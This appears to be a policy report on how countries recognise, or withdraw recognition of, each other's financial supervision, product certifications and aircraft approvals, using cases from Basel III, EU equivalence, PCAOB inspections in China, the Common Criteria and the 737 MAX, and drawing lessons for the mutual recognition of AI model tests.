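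Reviews are also infrequent. The Basel Committee last reviewed the EU's capital rules in December 2014 and, according to its timetable, will publish the next review in the second quarter of 2029. That review will cover how the EU calculates risk-weighted assets, but not the definition of capital. Between reviews, a country that improves its rules can ask for a better grade, but the handbook has no equivalent procedure for lowering the grade of a country whose rules have weakened.

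FATF has shortened its review cycle from about ten years to six, according to Dalip (2022), in *AMLi Guest Writer on the potential impact of FATF’s revised methodology*. In the earlier calculation about the threat of withdrawal, a government that gives each year nine-tenths the weight of the year before stays strict only if its partner would notice leniency within about eight years. Shortening the cycle to six years therefore makes it short enough to deter such a government, provided that the government would lose recognition after a bad review. For AI, where developers replace their models within months, even six years would be far too long.

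FATF's critics add that the grey list falls mostly on weaker countries. The United States has never been on it, despite those ratings for company ownership. FATF can fairly reply that the United States did well on most other outcomes in 2016 and was far from meeting the triggers for listing. But the triggers count failures without adjusting for a country's size, and a hidden company in Delaware can do more harm abroad than one in a small state. The financial cost of listing is also uneven. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the fall in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital.

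FATF has responded by revising how it lists countries. The current round of evaluations began in 2024 and produced its first reports, on Belgium and Malaysia, in October 2025. It puts more weight on effectiveness. FATF now focuses its lists on the countries that pose the greatest risk to the international financial system, and offers support to those with little capacity. It is too early to say whether these changes will lead to a rich country with serious failings being listed.

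### The unfinished Basel III rules

The final part of Basel III, the package of standards that followed the 2008 crisis, limits how far banks can reduce their capital requirements by using their own risk models. It does this mainly through an output floor. If the standard method gives a bank risk-weighted assets of 100, the bank's own models can eventually lower that figure to no less than 72.5. The rules were due to start in January 2022, but the Basel Committee delayed them by a year because of the pandemic, according to JD Supra's *Prudential regulation in 2026*.

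The Basel Committee reported that three-quarters of its members had published all the final rules by the end of September 2026, but only 47% had them fully in force. Around 85% had put the output floor and the new credit risk rules into effect. Little more than 40% had done so for the rules on market risk, which covers losses from changing prices.

The United States is the most important laggard. In 2023 its regulators proposed rules that would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 16%, but they abandoned that version after the banks campaigned against it. A new proposal followed in 2026, but Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) reported in May, in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, that it set no deadline for banks to comply.

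The American delay led the EU and Britain to delay too. The EU has applied most of the rules since January 2025 but has twice postponed those on market risk, most recently to January 2027, so that its banks would not face them before their American competitors. Britain moved its start date from January 2026 to January 2027 to see what the United States would do, and has given banks another year for market-risk models. Regulators themselves said they were holding back a stricter rule because of foreign competition, which is much clearer evidence of a drag effect than anything in the studies of bank lending. Peer assessment did not prevent these delays. But neither the EU nor Britain dropped the rules, and the Committee's public record of who is late may be part of the reason.

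The Committee has since made delay more embarrassing. Any member, including the United States, that has not published all its final rules on risk-weighted assets by 1 January 2028 will automatically get the lowest grade, non-compliant, until it does.

The Basel Committee rated Britain's rules on stable funding and on large exposures to single borrowers "largely compliant" in December 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025). In October 2026 the Committee published reviews of several members' rules on the leverage ratio, including those of Britain, Japan and Switzerland. The leverage ratio compares a bank's capital with its total exposures, without weighting them for risk. Reviews of the EU and the United States are due in the second quarter of 2027.

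Britain's new Basel 3.1 rules will affect banks differently. Mok (2026), in *UK banks face divergent Basel 3.1 capital outcomes*, reports that Lloyds expects to benefit twice over, while an increase in Barclays' risk-weighted assets could reduce its relief from other requirements. Meanwhile, according to the Bank of England's *The bank capital framework*, the Bank has lowered its benchmark for capital across the banking system from about 14% of risk-weighted assets to about 13%, after weighing the costs of capital to the economy against the benefits. The Basel Committee has no reason to object, because 13% is still well above its minimum. Its reviews can show when a country has fallen below that minimum, but they don't lower a country's grade for moving down towards it.

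## When recognition was withdrawn, and what followed

The EU faced almost no consequences for its bad grade from the Basel Committee, and it kept its exemption for derivatives. A host country that relies on a foreign supervisor can impose a stronger sanction by ending that reliance. In the hypothetical contest for ten AI tests, the fear of losing recognition could keep country A's tests strict. Host countries in finance have carried out this threat a few times and backed away from it at least once, which provides some evidence of how well it works.

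### Swiss shares and a stalled treaty

Since January 2018, EU law has required investment firms in the EU to trade most shares either on EU exchanges or on foreign exchanges whose rules the European Commission has found equivalent. The requirement applied to any share traded regularly in the EU, including those of the largest Swiss companies. Without an equivalence decision, a fund manager in Frankfurt could no longer have bought those shares in Zurich.

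The Commission found the Swiss rules equivalent in December 2017, but only for one year. Bruegel's *The consequences of Switzerland’s lost equivalence status* (2019) explains that an extension depended on progress towards a much wider treaty on how to interpret and update the roughly 120 agreements between Switzerland and the EU. The two sides had a draft by the end of 2018, and the Commission extended equivalence by six months. But consultations in Switzerland raised doubts about state subsidies, wage protection and EU citizens' right to move there. The Swiss parliament told the government to seek improvements, the Commission refused to renegotiate, and equivalence expired on 30 June 2019.

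Switzerland had prepared its reply seven months earlier. SIF's *Measure to protect Swiss stock exchange infrastructure* (2025), a chronology from the Swiss government's office for international finance, describes a rule requiring foreign exchanges to get Swiss permission to trade certain Swiss shares. The rule was to have no practical effect while equivalence lasted. On 1 July 2019 Switzerland used it to stop EU exchanges from trading Swiss shares. The EU requirement no longer covered Swiss shares once they stopped trading in the EU, so the fund manager in Frankfurt could go on buying them in Zurich.

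More than 300 Swiss shares left EU trading venues, which had handled around 30% of their turnover, according to Global Trading's *Minimal Disruption In Swiss Equity Trading Volumes, So Far* (2019). Much of that business went to SIX, the main Swiss exchange. The share of trading in Swiss stocks on SIX's primary market rose from 37% in June to 50.9% in July, according to The TRADE's *The only game in town*. SIX's chief executive called July "an excellent month" in an interview relayed by Swissinfo, but Mason's *EU row with Bern* (2019) reports that he also feared the dispute might eventually hurt investment in Swiss markets.

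A decision meant to put pressure on Switzerland therefore took business away from the EU's own trading venues. EU investment firms also sometimes paid higher fees in Switzerland than they had paid at home. Swiss companies were affected too. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, they could no longer list their shares in both markets, or pay for an EU takeover with Swiss-listed shares unless they also offered cash.

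The pressure did not produce the treaty. Switzerland broke off the talks in May 2021 and later moved its countermeasure into permanent law. The dispute over share trading ended because the EU narrowed its requirement. Since March 2024 the requirement has covered only shares with identification numbers from European Economic Area countries, and most Swiss shares have Swiss numbers. Switzerland lifted the countermeasure on 1 May 2025, still without an equivalence decision. The Swiss Federal Council promised in *Federal Council to remove EU from stock exchange protection list* (2025) to keep seeking one.

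The three points that stalled the treaty talks had nothing to do with the supervision of share trading, though the Commission could argue that the treaty mattered to equivalence because it would have settled how Switzerland adapts when EU law changes. Britain had just left the EU and still had the EU's financial rules on its books when it recognised the Swiss exchanges in February 2021, so it is hard to believe that Swiss supervision was too weak for the EU.

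### Credit ratings and the moving standard

Four weeks after Swiss equivalence expired, the Commission repealed its equivalence decisions on credit rating agencies for Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore. It had let a decision lapse before but had never repealed one, according to a Commission release reprinted in Markets Media's *European Commission Sets Out Equivalence Policy*.

The European Commission did not accuse the five countries of relaxing their rules. Its decision on Australia, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/1276* (2019), confirmed that the Australian system still met every condition it had met in 2012. But the EU had tightened its own law in 2013, and Australia had not followed. EU law now forbade an agency to rate a company that owned more than 10% of the agency, for instance, while Australian law had only a general duty to manage conflicts of interest.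 Australian agencies also did not have to consult the market before making an important change to their methods, or publish on their websites the errors they found in those methods. The Commission did not insist on identical wording everywhere, and accepted that Australia protected confidential information credibly by different means.

The repeal took effect only 20 days after publication, but the five governments had known about the new rules for six years. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, published its list of the gaps in November 2017, and the EU did not begin to apply the rules to foreign countries until June 2018.

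Little changed afterwards because hardly anybody was using the recognition. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Credit Rating Equivalence Decisions Repealed for Some; Reaffirmed for Others* (2019), no agency in the five countries had obtained the certification that must follow an equivalence decision before EU banks can use its ratings. Large international groups could still have a European sister company endorse their foreign ratings. The five governments discussed the gaps with the Commission and decided that there was too little business to justify new laws.

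Agencies in the United States, Japan and Mexico were certified, and all three countries kept their equivalence. Hong Kong also kept its equivalence, although it had no certified agency. The pattern suggests that governments keep up with a host's rules mainly when losing recognition would hurt their firms, but nine countries are too few to be sure.

The repeals also show that a country can lose equivalence without changing its rules, because the host compares them with its own current rules. The host has a good case for doing so. If the EU concluded in 2013 that its old rules had failed to control conflicts of interest, similar rules in Australia presumably failed too. But a government that wants to stay equivalent has to keep following laws made by a parliament in which it has no vote. Lawyers at the time read the repeals as a warning to Britain, which was about to leave the EU with identical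 rules and the freedom to change them.

Standards for AI tests will probably change much faster than standards for credit ratings. Suppose country B revises its testing standard every six months as models improve, and country A's institute needs nine months to adopt each revision. A would never be up to date, however good its testers were. If B gave A nine months' grace after each revision, A could keep its recognition, but its tests would always be one or two versions behind B's. This lag might be acceptable for a change in how testers report their margin of error, but it would be dangerous if B had revised the standard because models had learned to recognise the old tasks. B would therefore need to separate urgent revisions from routine ones, and after an urgent revision it might do the missing test itself until A caught up.

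### Six Indian clearing houses

In 2019 the EU also tightened its rules on foreign clearing houses. ESMA had to review all the foreign clearing houses it already recognised and sign new cooperation agreements with their home authorities by March 2022. Six of the clearing houses were Indian. The Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, supervises the most important one, the Clearing Corporation of India, which handles trades in government bonds and interest-rate derivatives. The securities regulator, SEBI, supervises three others, and the authority for India's international financial centres supervises the remaining two.

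None of the three Indian authorities signed an agreement that met the new EU requirements. On 31 October 2022 ESMA (2022) announced that it would withdraw recognition from all six clearing houses on 30 April 2023. The Commission did not revoke its 2016 finding that Indian rules were equivalent and Indian supervision was effective. ESMA decided to withdraw recognition because it had no guaranteed way to get information and cooperation from the supervisors.

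The Reserve Bank objected that ESMA wanted to audit and inspect the Clearing Corporation directly. Its deputy governor, T. Rabi Sankar, said that such agreements should rest on mutual trust and deference to local regulation, according to Ambey (2024), in *European banks get relief; can continue CCIL ops post Oct*. This is understandable, since few central banks would welcome foreign inspectors in the institution that settles trades in their own government's debt. The EU also had a reasonable argument, because a host that cannot get information from abroad will notice a decline in supervision too late. Its demand could also be met. ESMA had just recognised clearing houses in Malaysia, Taiwan, Colombia and Israel, whose authorities had signed its standard agreement, when the Indian withdrawal took effect, according to FX News Group's *ESMA announces four newly recognised TC-CCPs*.

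The withdrawal hurt European banks. BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole, Société Générale and Deutsche Bank dealt directly with the Clearing Corporation and would have had to go through Indian banks instead, which would have cost more. French banks told their supervisors that leaving the clearing houses and transferring their positions would take a long time, according to the Banque de France's *Termination of membership towards Indian central counterparties* (2023).

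In February 2023, ten weeks before the withdrawal took effect, the French and German supervisors gave their banks until 31 October 2024 to comply. ESMA's *Decision of AMF/ACPR and BaFin regarding actions relating to their domestic participants* (2023) noted that the supervisors would "not prioritise enforcement actions" in the meantime. As the new deadline approached, an Indian finance ministry official told Ambey that the deadline was "no longer relevant". Bhatia and Das (2024) reported in *European banks to continue dealing with Indian clearing firms post October* that, according to people familiar with the matter, the supervisors had asked the banks to carry on while looking for other arrangements. The supervisors declined to comment. If these accounts are right, EU members tolerated continued dealings with the Indian clearing firms even though the EU had legally withdrawn recognition.

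An agreement between the Reserve Bank and the Bank of England in December 2023 offered a model for resolving the dispute. It let the Bank of England rely on Indian supervision, and Indian officials suggested that ESMA could sign something similar. ESMA and the Reserve Bank reached their own agreement on 27 January 2026. The Reserve Bank of India (2026) describes it as a framework for ESMA to rely on the Reserve Bank's supervision, which seems close to what India had wanted all along. Rediff's *RBI-Esma MoU set to end CCIL impasse* (2026) presents it as part of the wider trade pact between India and the EU, so trade diplomacy may have helped as much as any argument about supervision.

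The Clearing Corporation could then apply again, and ESMA recognised it from 30 June 2026 (ESMA, 2026). It is in Tier 1, so the EU leaves most of the supervision to the Reserve Bank. In September ESMA also signed an agreement with SEBI. The agreement puts the two authorities "on equal footing" and binds both to the same cooperation duties (ESMA, 2026). The three clearing houses under SEBI can now reapply. ESMA was still negotiating with the third Indian authority when it announced the agreement.

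After more than three years, the EU gained a formal channel for information. There is no sign that the withdrawal made Indian rules stricter, but the EU had not asked for that. How the agreement works in a crisis will determine whether ESMA could learn of a problem in Mumbai much sooner than before.

ESMA had much less room for compromise over three clearing houses in the United Arab Emirates. FATF put the country on its grey list in March 2022, and a year later the Commission added it to the EU's own list of countries with serious weaknesses in their controls on money laundering. EU law forbids ESMA to recognise a clearing house in a country on the EU list, so ESMA withdrew recognition in July 2023 and gave users three months to adapt, according to Markets Media's *ESMA Withdraws Recognition of 3 CCPs in Dubai* (2023). Under an automatic rule like this, a bad review has consequences, unlike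 a bad grade from the Basel Committee, and there is little room for favouritism. But the three clearing houses lost recognition over failings that they had not caused and could not correct.

### British clearing houses and a deadline that keeps moving

Britain's clearing houses pose the opposite problem for the EU. They handle so much European business that the EU considers its dependence on them dangerous but has not been able to cut them off.

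When Britain left the single market, the European Commission granted British clearing houses equivalence only until June 2022, so that the EU could build up its own clearing. The Commission later conceded that this was too short. It extended equivalence in February 2022 to 30 June 2025, and in January 2025 to 30 June 2028. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) has extended its recognition of the three clearing houses to match. Two of them, LCH and ICE Clear Europe, are in Tier 2, which means ESMA supervises them directly alongside the Bank of England.

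The responsible commissioner explained the extensions by saying "we are avoiding short-term risks", according to Agence Europe's *Central counterparties, equivalence of UK and EU rules extended*, and the Commission has not claimed that they reward good British rules. Yet ESMA had concluded in December 2021 that the EU's existing powers were insufficient to manage the risks from some services of the British clearing houses, according to the Council of the EU (2024). The two positions are compatible, because relying on London over ten years may be risky but leaving it within six months would be riskier.

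Each extension has nevertheless made the next deadline harder to take seriously. Before the latest extension, financial firms had asked the Commission to drop the time limit, according to PostTrade 360's *EU's extension of UK CCP equivalence to 2028 was appreciated mostly* (2025). The time limit burdens firms even if recognition never ends, because they have to plan for that possibility.

The EU has since begun to build the alternative it lacked. Under a law in force since December 2024, certain EU firms must keep an account with a clearing house inside the EU (National Law Review, *EMIR 3 active account clearing threshold and exemptions*, 2024). This is inconvenient for firms that were content with one account. But if, by 2028, those firms can move their trades to the EU account quickly, the EU will be able to let equivalence lapse without damaging its own banks, and British authorities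 will know it. The EU's purpose is to depend less on London, not to raise British standards, and nothing suggests that the deadlines have raised them.

### Chinese auditors and American inspectors

The US never relied on Chinese supervision of auditors. Its audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American exchanges, including firms in more than 50 foreign jurisdictions. For years the Chinese authorities obstructed inspections in mainland China and Hong Kong, but Chinese companies kept their American listings. The dispute resembles the others because the US, like the EU in India, threatened to close its market unless a foreign government let it carry out its own inspections.

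Under a law Congress passed in 2020, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) would determine each year whether it could fully inspect foreign auditors. If it was blocked for three years in a row, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would ban trading in the shares of companies that had used the uninspected auditors. In December 2021, the PCAOB found for the first time that it could not fully inspect auditors in China and Hong Kong. About 200 companies were at risk of a trading ban, according to Malay Mail (2022).

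China signed an agreement on 26 August 2022. According to PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), the agreement promised that American inspectors could choose which firms and audits to examine without consulting the Chinese authorities, see the complete working papers and keep what they needed, and question everybody involved in an audit.

The PCAOB then tested whether China would keep its word. It sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks, more than twice the usual team for such inspections. They examined eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC in Hong Kong, and deliberately included large state-owned companies of the kind that China had previously kept off limits. They also asked for documents in two batches, halfway through and at the end, to see whether both would arrive on time, and both did. On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB cancelled its finding from the year before, which reset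 the count towards a ban. Congress strengthened the threat after it had worked, reducing the number of blocked years needed for a ban from three to two at the end of that month.

Erica Williams, the PCAOB's chair at the time, said in a statement published by the PCAOB (2022) that only the leverage from Congress had made the access possible. As an American official, she had reason to credit Congress, but the sequence of events supports her claim, since the long refusal to allow inspections ended within two years of the law. Some companies did not stay to be inspected, and in August 2022 five state-owned groups, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange.

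It is less clear whether Chinese audits have improved. In 2022 the inspectors found many potential deficiencies, about the same number as in first inspections elsewhere, and Williams warned against reading the result as "a clean bill of health". A larger round of inspections followed in 2023. In July 2025 the PCAOB barred a Hong Kong firm, and fined the firm and its only partner a combined $75,000, over audits of Luckin Coffee and two other companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025). American regulators can now find and punish bad audits that they could not see before, which should make auditors more careful, though nobody has shown that it has.

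The access also needs constant attention. In February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told senators that new members of the PCAOB would examine how robust that access was (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). In October the PCAOB's new chairman spent four days in China, where he watched inspections in Shanghai and met senior officials (China Economic Review, 2026, *US top auditor visits China for inspections*). The agreement is still backed by the threat of a new finding against China, which the PCAOB can issue at any time without waiting for the annual review.

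### Safeguard or bargaining tool

| Case | Legal trigger | Notice | Who bore the cost | Did standards rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss exchanges | A time limit expired; renewal depended on a wider treaty | A final extension of six months | EU trading venues and investment firms; Swiss companies that wanted two listings | No |
| Credit ratings | Five countries did not match stricter EU rules | 20 days, but six years after the EU changed its law | Almost nobody | No |
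| Indian clearing houses | No cooperation agreement | Six months, then a long period of tolerance | Mainly four European banks | No sign of it, but cooperation improved |
| British clearing houses | A time limit, now 30 June 2028 | More than three years at the latest extension | EU firms that need a second account | No, and this was not the aim |
| Auditors in China | A trading ban after repeated refusals of access | Three years, later two | Chinese companies and their investors, while the threat lasted | Access did; audit quality is uncertain |

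A host country may withdraw recognition as a safeguard, because foreign rules or supervision no longer protect its public, or as a bargaining tool, to win a concession on something else. Officials rarely admit to bargaining, so it helps to ask what the home country would have to do to regain recognition. Australia could have regained equivalence by amending its law on rating agencies. Switzerland had to accept a treaty that touched on wages and migration, which its financial supervisors had no power to do.

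In FIA's *European Commission equivalence moves raise market access concerns* (2019), Chris Bates, a partner at the law firm Clifford Chance, concluded from the Swiss case that the Commission thought it could "weaponise" equivalence for unrelated political purposes. The Commission would probably dispute that word, though it openly claims wide discretion.

The US used its threat against China as a bargaining tool, because it wanted an agreement and didn't want companies to leave its stock exchanges. But it demanded the ability to check audits, which is what a safeguard is meant to secure. The EU made a similar demand of India. Hard bargaining over supervision itself seems legitimate as long as the demand would reduce the host's risk.

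Withdrawing recognition as leverage in an unrelated dispute does more lasting damage. If a home government believes that its recognition depends on tariffs or foreign policy, it has little to gain from improving its supervision and strong reason to prepare a countermeasure, as Switzerland did. The same would happen if country B stopped accepting country A's AI tests during a trade dispute. A's institute would learn nothing about the quality of its tests, and A might retaliate by withholding models from B. The 2026 dispute over British access to American models has made that risk easier to imagine.

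### What makes the threat credible

A threat to withdraw recognition can raise standards only if withdrawal would hurt the host less than tolerating the fault, and would hurt the home country more than correcting it. The EU's threat to Britain fails the first condition, because withdrawal would have hurt the EU's own banks. The repeal for Australia failed the second, because Australia had almost nothing to lose. Switzerland had a lot to lose but found a way to avoid the loss. Both conditions probably held in the Chinese case. Chinese companies wanted American investors badly enough for their government to let inspectors in, and American investors could do without 200 Chinese shares more easily than European banks could do without London's clearing houses.

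A host improves its position by having an alternative before it needs one. For country B, this could be a second foreign institute whose tests it also accepts, or a small team of its own that can take over the most important tests. B may also need an alternative to the model itself. If B's hospitals all run on one model from country A, B's government is in roughly the same position as the EU with British clearing houses, and A knows that B will extend the deadline.

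Gradual steps help because a government will more readily take a small step than a drastic one. Under the American law, a finding that China had blocked inspections warned investors and brought the ban a year closer, but people could still trade. B could start by publishing its doubts about A's tests, then repeat a sample of those tests, and then refuse recognition for new models while people went on using the old ones. These steps would have to be much quicker than the American ones, because developers replace their models several times in two or three years.

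The right amount of notice depends on how long users need to switch. The 20 days for credit ratings did no harm because nobody had to switch. Six months was too short for the banks using the Indian clearing houses, and supervisors responded by hardly enforcing the withdrawal, which was worse than setting a longer deadline they meant to enforce. Many companies could probably replace an AI model faster than a bank can move years of outstanding swaps to another clearing house, so withdrawal might be easier in AI, at least where users have not built their systems around a single model. If a model turned out to be dangerous, B would need an emergency power to act without notice, like the one in the agreement between Britain and Switzerland.

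The home country also needs to know how to regain recognition, or it has no reason to correct the fault. China had three written criteria to meet, and the PCAOB reversed its finding less than four months after the agreement. The Clearing Corporation of India regained recognition five months after the Reserve Bank signed, although it had taken years to get that signature. B could tell A in advance what proof it would accept that A's testing had recovered, such as a visit to the institute and a successful repeat of 20 tests that B had chosen.

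## Recognising test results: computer security, aircraft and medical devices

A financial supervisor who relies on a foreign colleague trusts a judgement about how a firm behaves, and the firm may behave differently next month. An AI test result is narrower, describing what happened when testers did certain things to a particular version of a product. Countries have accepted such findings from each other for decades, about computer security products, aircraft and medical devices. A host country could usually check the findings, since it can obtain the same firewall or aircraft, but it recognises foreign tests to avoid that work.

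### How a security certificate crosses borders

Governments that buy firewalls, smart cards and encryption software want to know that the security features work. The Common Criteria is an international standard for testing such products. Countries that join the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept certificates from one another's national schemes.

The vendor first writes a security target, a document that sets out the product's security features. Many types of product also have a protection profile, which *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes as a reusable template of requirements for a class of products. The vendor then hires a laboratory that the national certification body has licensed. The laboratory studies the design, tests the product, looks for ways to break in and reports its verdict. The certification body, usually a government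 security agency, reviews this work and issues the certificate.

In March 2018, for example, Applus Laboratories finished evaluating a program by Panda Security, a company in Bilbao. According to the record on sec-certs, a database of certified products, Panda sponsored the evaluation, and the certification body belonged to Spain's intelligence service. A ministry in Japan could rely on the resulting certificate without knowing anything about Applus.

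The standard has seven assurance levels. Common Criteria India, the Indian scheme, explains that a higher level doesn't necessarily mean better security, only that the evaluators verified the vendor's claims more extensively. In 2002 Microsoft's Windows 2000 earned a certificate at level 4, but against a profile that assumed well-managed users with no hostile intent. The certificate was accurate, but it was little evidence of how well Windows 2000 would resist an attack over the internet. Country B would likewise need to know what the testers of an AI model had assumed about its users.

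A country that wants to issue certificates must first let experts from other issuing countries watch it handle real evaluations. Foreign experts are supposed to return at least every five years. They look at how the certification body does its work, so their findings are more useful to a host than those of the Basel Committee's assessors, who look only at rules. But they see only a few cases, and a laboratory is likely to be careful with an evaluation it knows foreigners will examine.

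### The retreat of 2014

Under an earlier arrangement, from 2000, members recognised each other's certificates up to level 4. At the higher levels much depended on the evaluators' judgement, and some members, particularly the United States, doubted that laboratories in different countries were equally thorough. The members replaced the arrangement on 8 September 2014. According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from the German security agency BSI, members now recognise certificates only up to level 2, along with the vendor's procedures for fixing flaws, unless the certificate is based on a collaborative protection profile. Vendors, laboratories and government agencies from several countries write these profiles together, and supporting documents specify how to test each requirement. A product evaluated without such a profile can still get a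 level 4 certificate at home, but other members need only treat it as level 2.

The members thus kept automatic recognition for basic checks and for tests they had designed together. This protects the host, but at level 2 evaluators only have to show that a product resists attackers with basic skills and equipment. A group of European countries continued to recognise each other's certificates at higher levels, especially for smart cards. Their agencies and laboratories had spent years comparing methods of attacking chips, so they had more reason to trust each other's results. The EU has since built its own certification scheme on that work. Country B could similarly accept simple AI tests from many institutes, and difficult ones only from institutes it had developed the methods with.

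Joint profiles take time to write, and new technology may not fit them. Sun and colleagues surveyed people in organisations that make or use computer products in late 2021. About 46% of those who answered the question agreed that the lack of an approved profile made certification difficult. The sample leaned towards Australia and people already involved with the standard. One respondent complained that there was no method for products that get some of their security from the cloud. A working group published its first guidance on this in February 2024, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*, many years after cloud services became common. Respondents also complained about cost and delay. Certificates now stay on the main list for five years, which would be several generations of AI models.

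Recognition also gives countries a reason to stop testing. Members may accept certificates without issuing any, and all five countries that joined between December 2024 and August 2025 did so on those terms, bringing the total to 36. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019 because its cyber security agency thought the scheme was no longer a good use of its resources, but it still recognises those issued by other members. New Zealand made a similar choice in 2021. These decisions save money, but a country without a scheme gradually loses the experts who could tell whether a foreign certificate can be trusted.

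### When the vendor pays the laboratory

Like Panda, vendors normally sponsor their own evaluations, choosing the laboratory and paying it. The security researcher Ross Anderson argued that they would therefore look for the laboratory likely to go easiest on them. Mutual recognition widens their choice, because they can use a laboratory in another country and still get a certificate that counts at home.

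In 2008 Anderson and his Cambridge colleagues Saar Drimer and Steven Murdoch showed that criminals could cheaply tap two widely used card-payment terminals and record customers' PINs. The British banks' trade association had described such terminals as evaluated under the Common Criteria, but no national body had certified them. The case supports the criticism of vendor-paid laboratories, but it also supports the main reply, that a government agency should review the laboratory's work before anyone relies on it.

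The risk of losing its licence also discourages a laboratory from being lenient. Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory makes a profit of $50,000 on each of ten evaluations a year, and that leniency would attract four more clients, adding $200,000 a year. If losing its licence would cost it five years' normal profit, or $2.5 million, leniency is profitable as long as the yearly chance of losing the licence is below 8%. A certification body that only reads reports may well not raise the chance to 8%, since a lenient laboratory can write a convincing report. It is more likely to do so if it repeats some of the tests, or if collaborative profiles give laboratories less freedom over what to test.

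Vendors can pay for testing without choosing who does it. This would meet a possible objection from the system's defenders, that taxpayers have little reason to pay for a profitable company's certificate. In a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, auditors hired by the factories tended to report pollution just under the legal limit when it was really higher. The researchers assigned other auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers introduced the changes together, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

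The AI Evaluator Forum's condition that payment should not depend on the findings would not by itself remove an AI testing laboratory's incentive to please the developer. A laboratory that receives the same fee whatever it finds can still hope that the developer will hire it again.

### What accreditation vouches for

Common Criteria laboratories normally need accreditation as well as a licence. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, sends assessors to check a laboratory's staff, equipment and methods against the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. The accreditation lists the kinds of test it covers. Laboratories also have to compare their results with those of other laboratories, for example by measuring identical samples that an organiser sends to each of them.

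Accreditors check each other in a similar way. Under an international arrangement signed in 2000, which the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) long ran, accreditors from other countries review each member about every four years. Members then accept one another's accreditations as equally reliable. When an importer in Kenya receives a test report from an accredited laboratory in South Korea, the Korean accreditor has checked the laboratory that tested the product, and foreign accreditors have checked the Korean accreditor. A Kenyan regulator may still decide that the result isn't good enough to let the product in.

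Accreditation shows that a laboratory is competent, not that the products it tests are safe. An accredited laboratory may correctly report that a toy contains ten times the legal limit of lead. Accreditation also doesn't make up for a poor test method. An accredited AI evaluator could follow every step of an agreed test and still miss a dangerous ability because the test required too little elicitation. Accreditors need a settled method to assess a laboratory against, and many AI tests are still too new to have one. Even so, accreditation could mean that country B doesn't have to inspect every foreign evaluator's staff and record-keeping itself.

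### The Boeing 737 MAX

An aircraft maker first asks its own country's authority to approve a new design. According to *Aviation Certification* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), an importing country's authority can then accept this approval, certify the aircraft again from the beginning, or validate the approval by evaluating the design against its own standards. Authorities rarely start again because certification is so complex. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) page on the EU–USA agreement, EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accept some of each other's approvals without technical review, and for others the importing authority's involvement depends on the risk.

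The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017, and EASA validated it the same month. One 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both crashes, a new software function called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor.

The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, including those of China and the EU, examined this in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). They did not object to delegation, which most aviation authorities practise, but they found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing may have had too few specialists, that some of its engineers had little experience of key technical matters, and that the FAA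 knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. They also found signs that the Boeing employees doing the FAA's work had come under undue pressure. MCAS had begun as a fairly mild function and become much more aggressive during development, but the safety assessments had not been adequately updated.

The European check did not catch the mistake. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) explains that the agency's original review focused on the new features it knew about, such as the engines, wing spoilers and cockpit displays, and on differences between European and American rules. Nobody had adequately told the agency that MCAS was new or critical. The FAA relied on Boeing's account of what mattered, and EASA relied largely on the FAA's and Boeing's, so an omission by Boeing could get past both authorities. Country B would run the same risk if it looked only at the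 dangers singled out in country A's report. It should also choose some checks of its own and insist on being told about changes made to the model after the test.

### What Europe and China did for themselves

China grounded the 737 Max the day after the second crash and EASA a day later, both before the FAA. EASA then set four conditions for letting it fly again. According to Fox Business' *Europe will not rely on FAA decision about 737 Max safety*, one was that EASA itself must approve Boeing's changes, because it would not accept the FAA's findings alone.

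EASA's review took more than 20 months and covered the whole flight control system. EASA audited Boeing and a supplier, and its own pilots flew the simulator and made test flights in Vancouver. Their simulator results sometimes differed from those in Boeing's documents. The review also identified a wiring fault that could have moved the tail stabiliser without a command, a risk the original certification should have eliminated. EASA let the aircraft fly again in January 2021, about two months after the FAA, but banned it from one type of precision approach because tests had not fully shown that it was safe there.

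EASA also got Boeing to agree to improve how its aircraft handle faulty sensor data, first on the later MAX 10 and then on aircraft already in service. Congress wrote similar improvements into American law. The FAA certified the MAX 10 in October 2026, which triggered new safety requirements across the MAX fleet (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). A host country that does some of its own checking can therefore help make a product safer in the country that made it too.

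China also insisted on approving the changes itself, on adequate pilot training, and on clearly established causes and proven remedies, according to China Daily. AIN's *China Signals Imminent Return to Service of 737 Max* (2021) reports that the Chinese regulator issued the necessary directive in December 2021. Chinese airlines did not resume commercial flights until January 2023, almost four years after the grounding. The published conditions were technical and much like Europe's, but relations between China and the United States were poor, so outsiders could not easily tell whether China was being cautious or bargaining.

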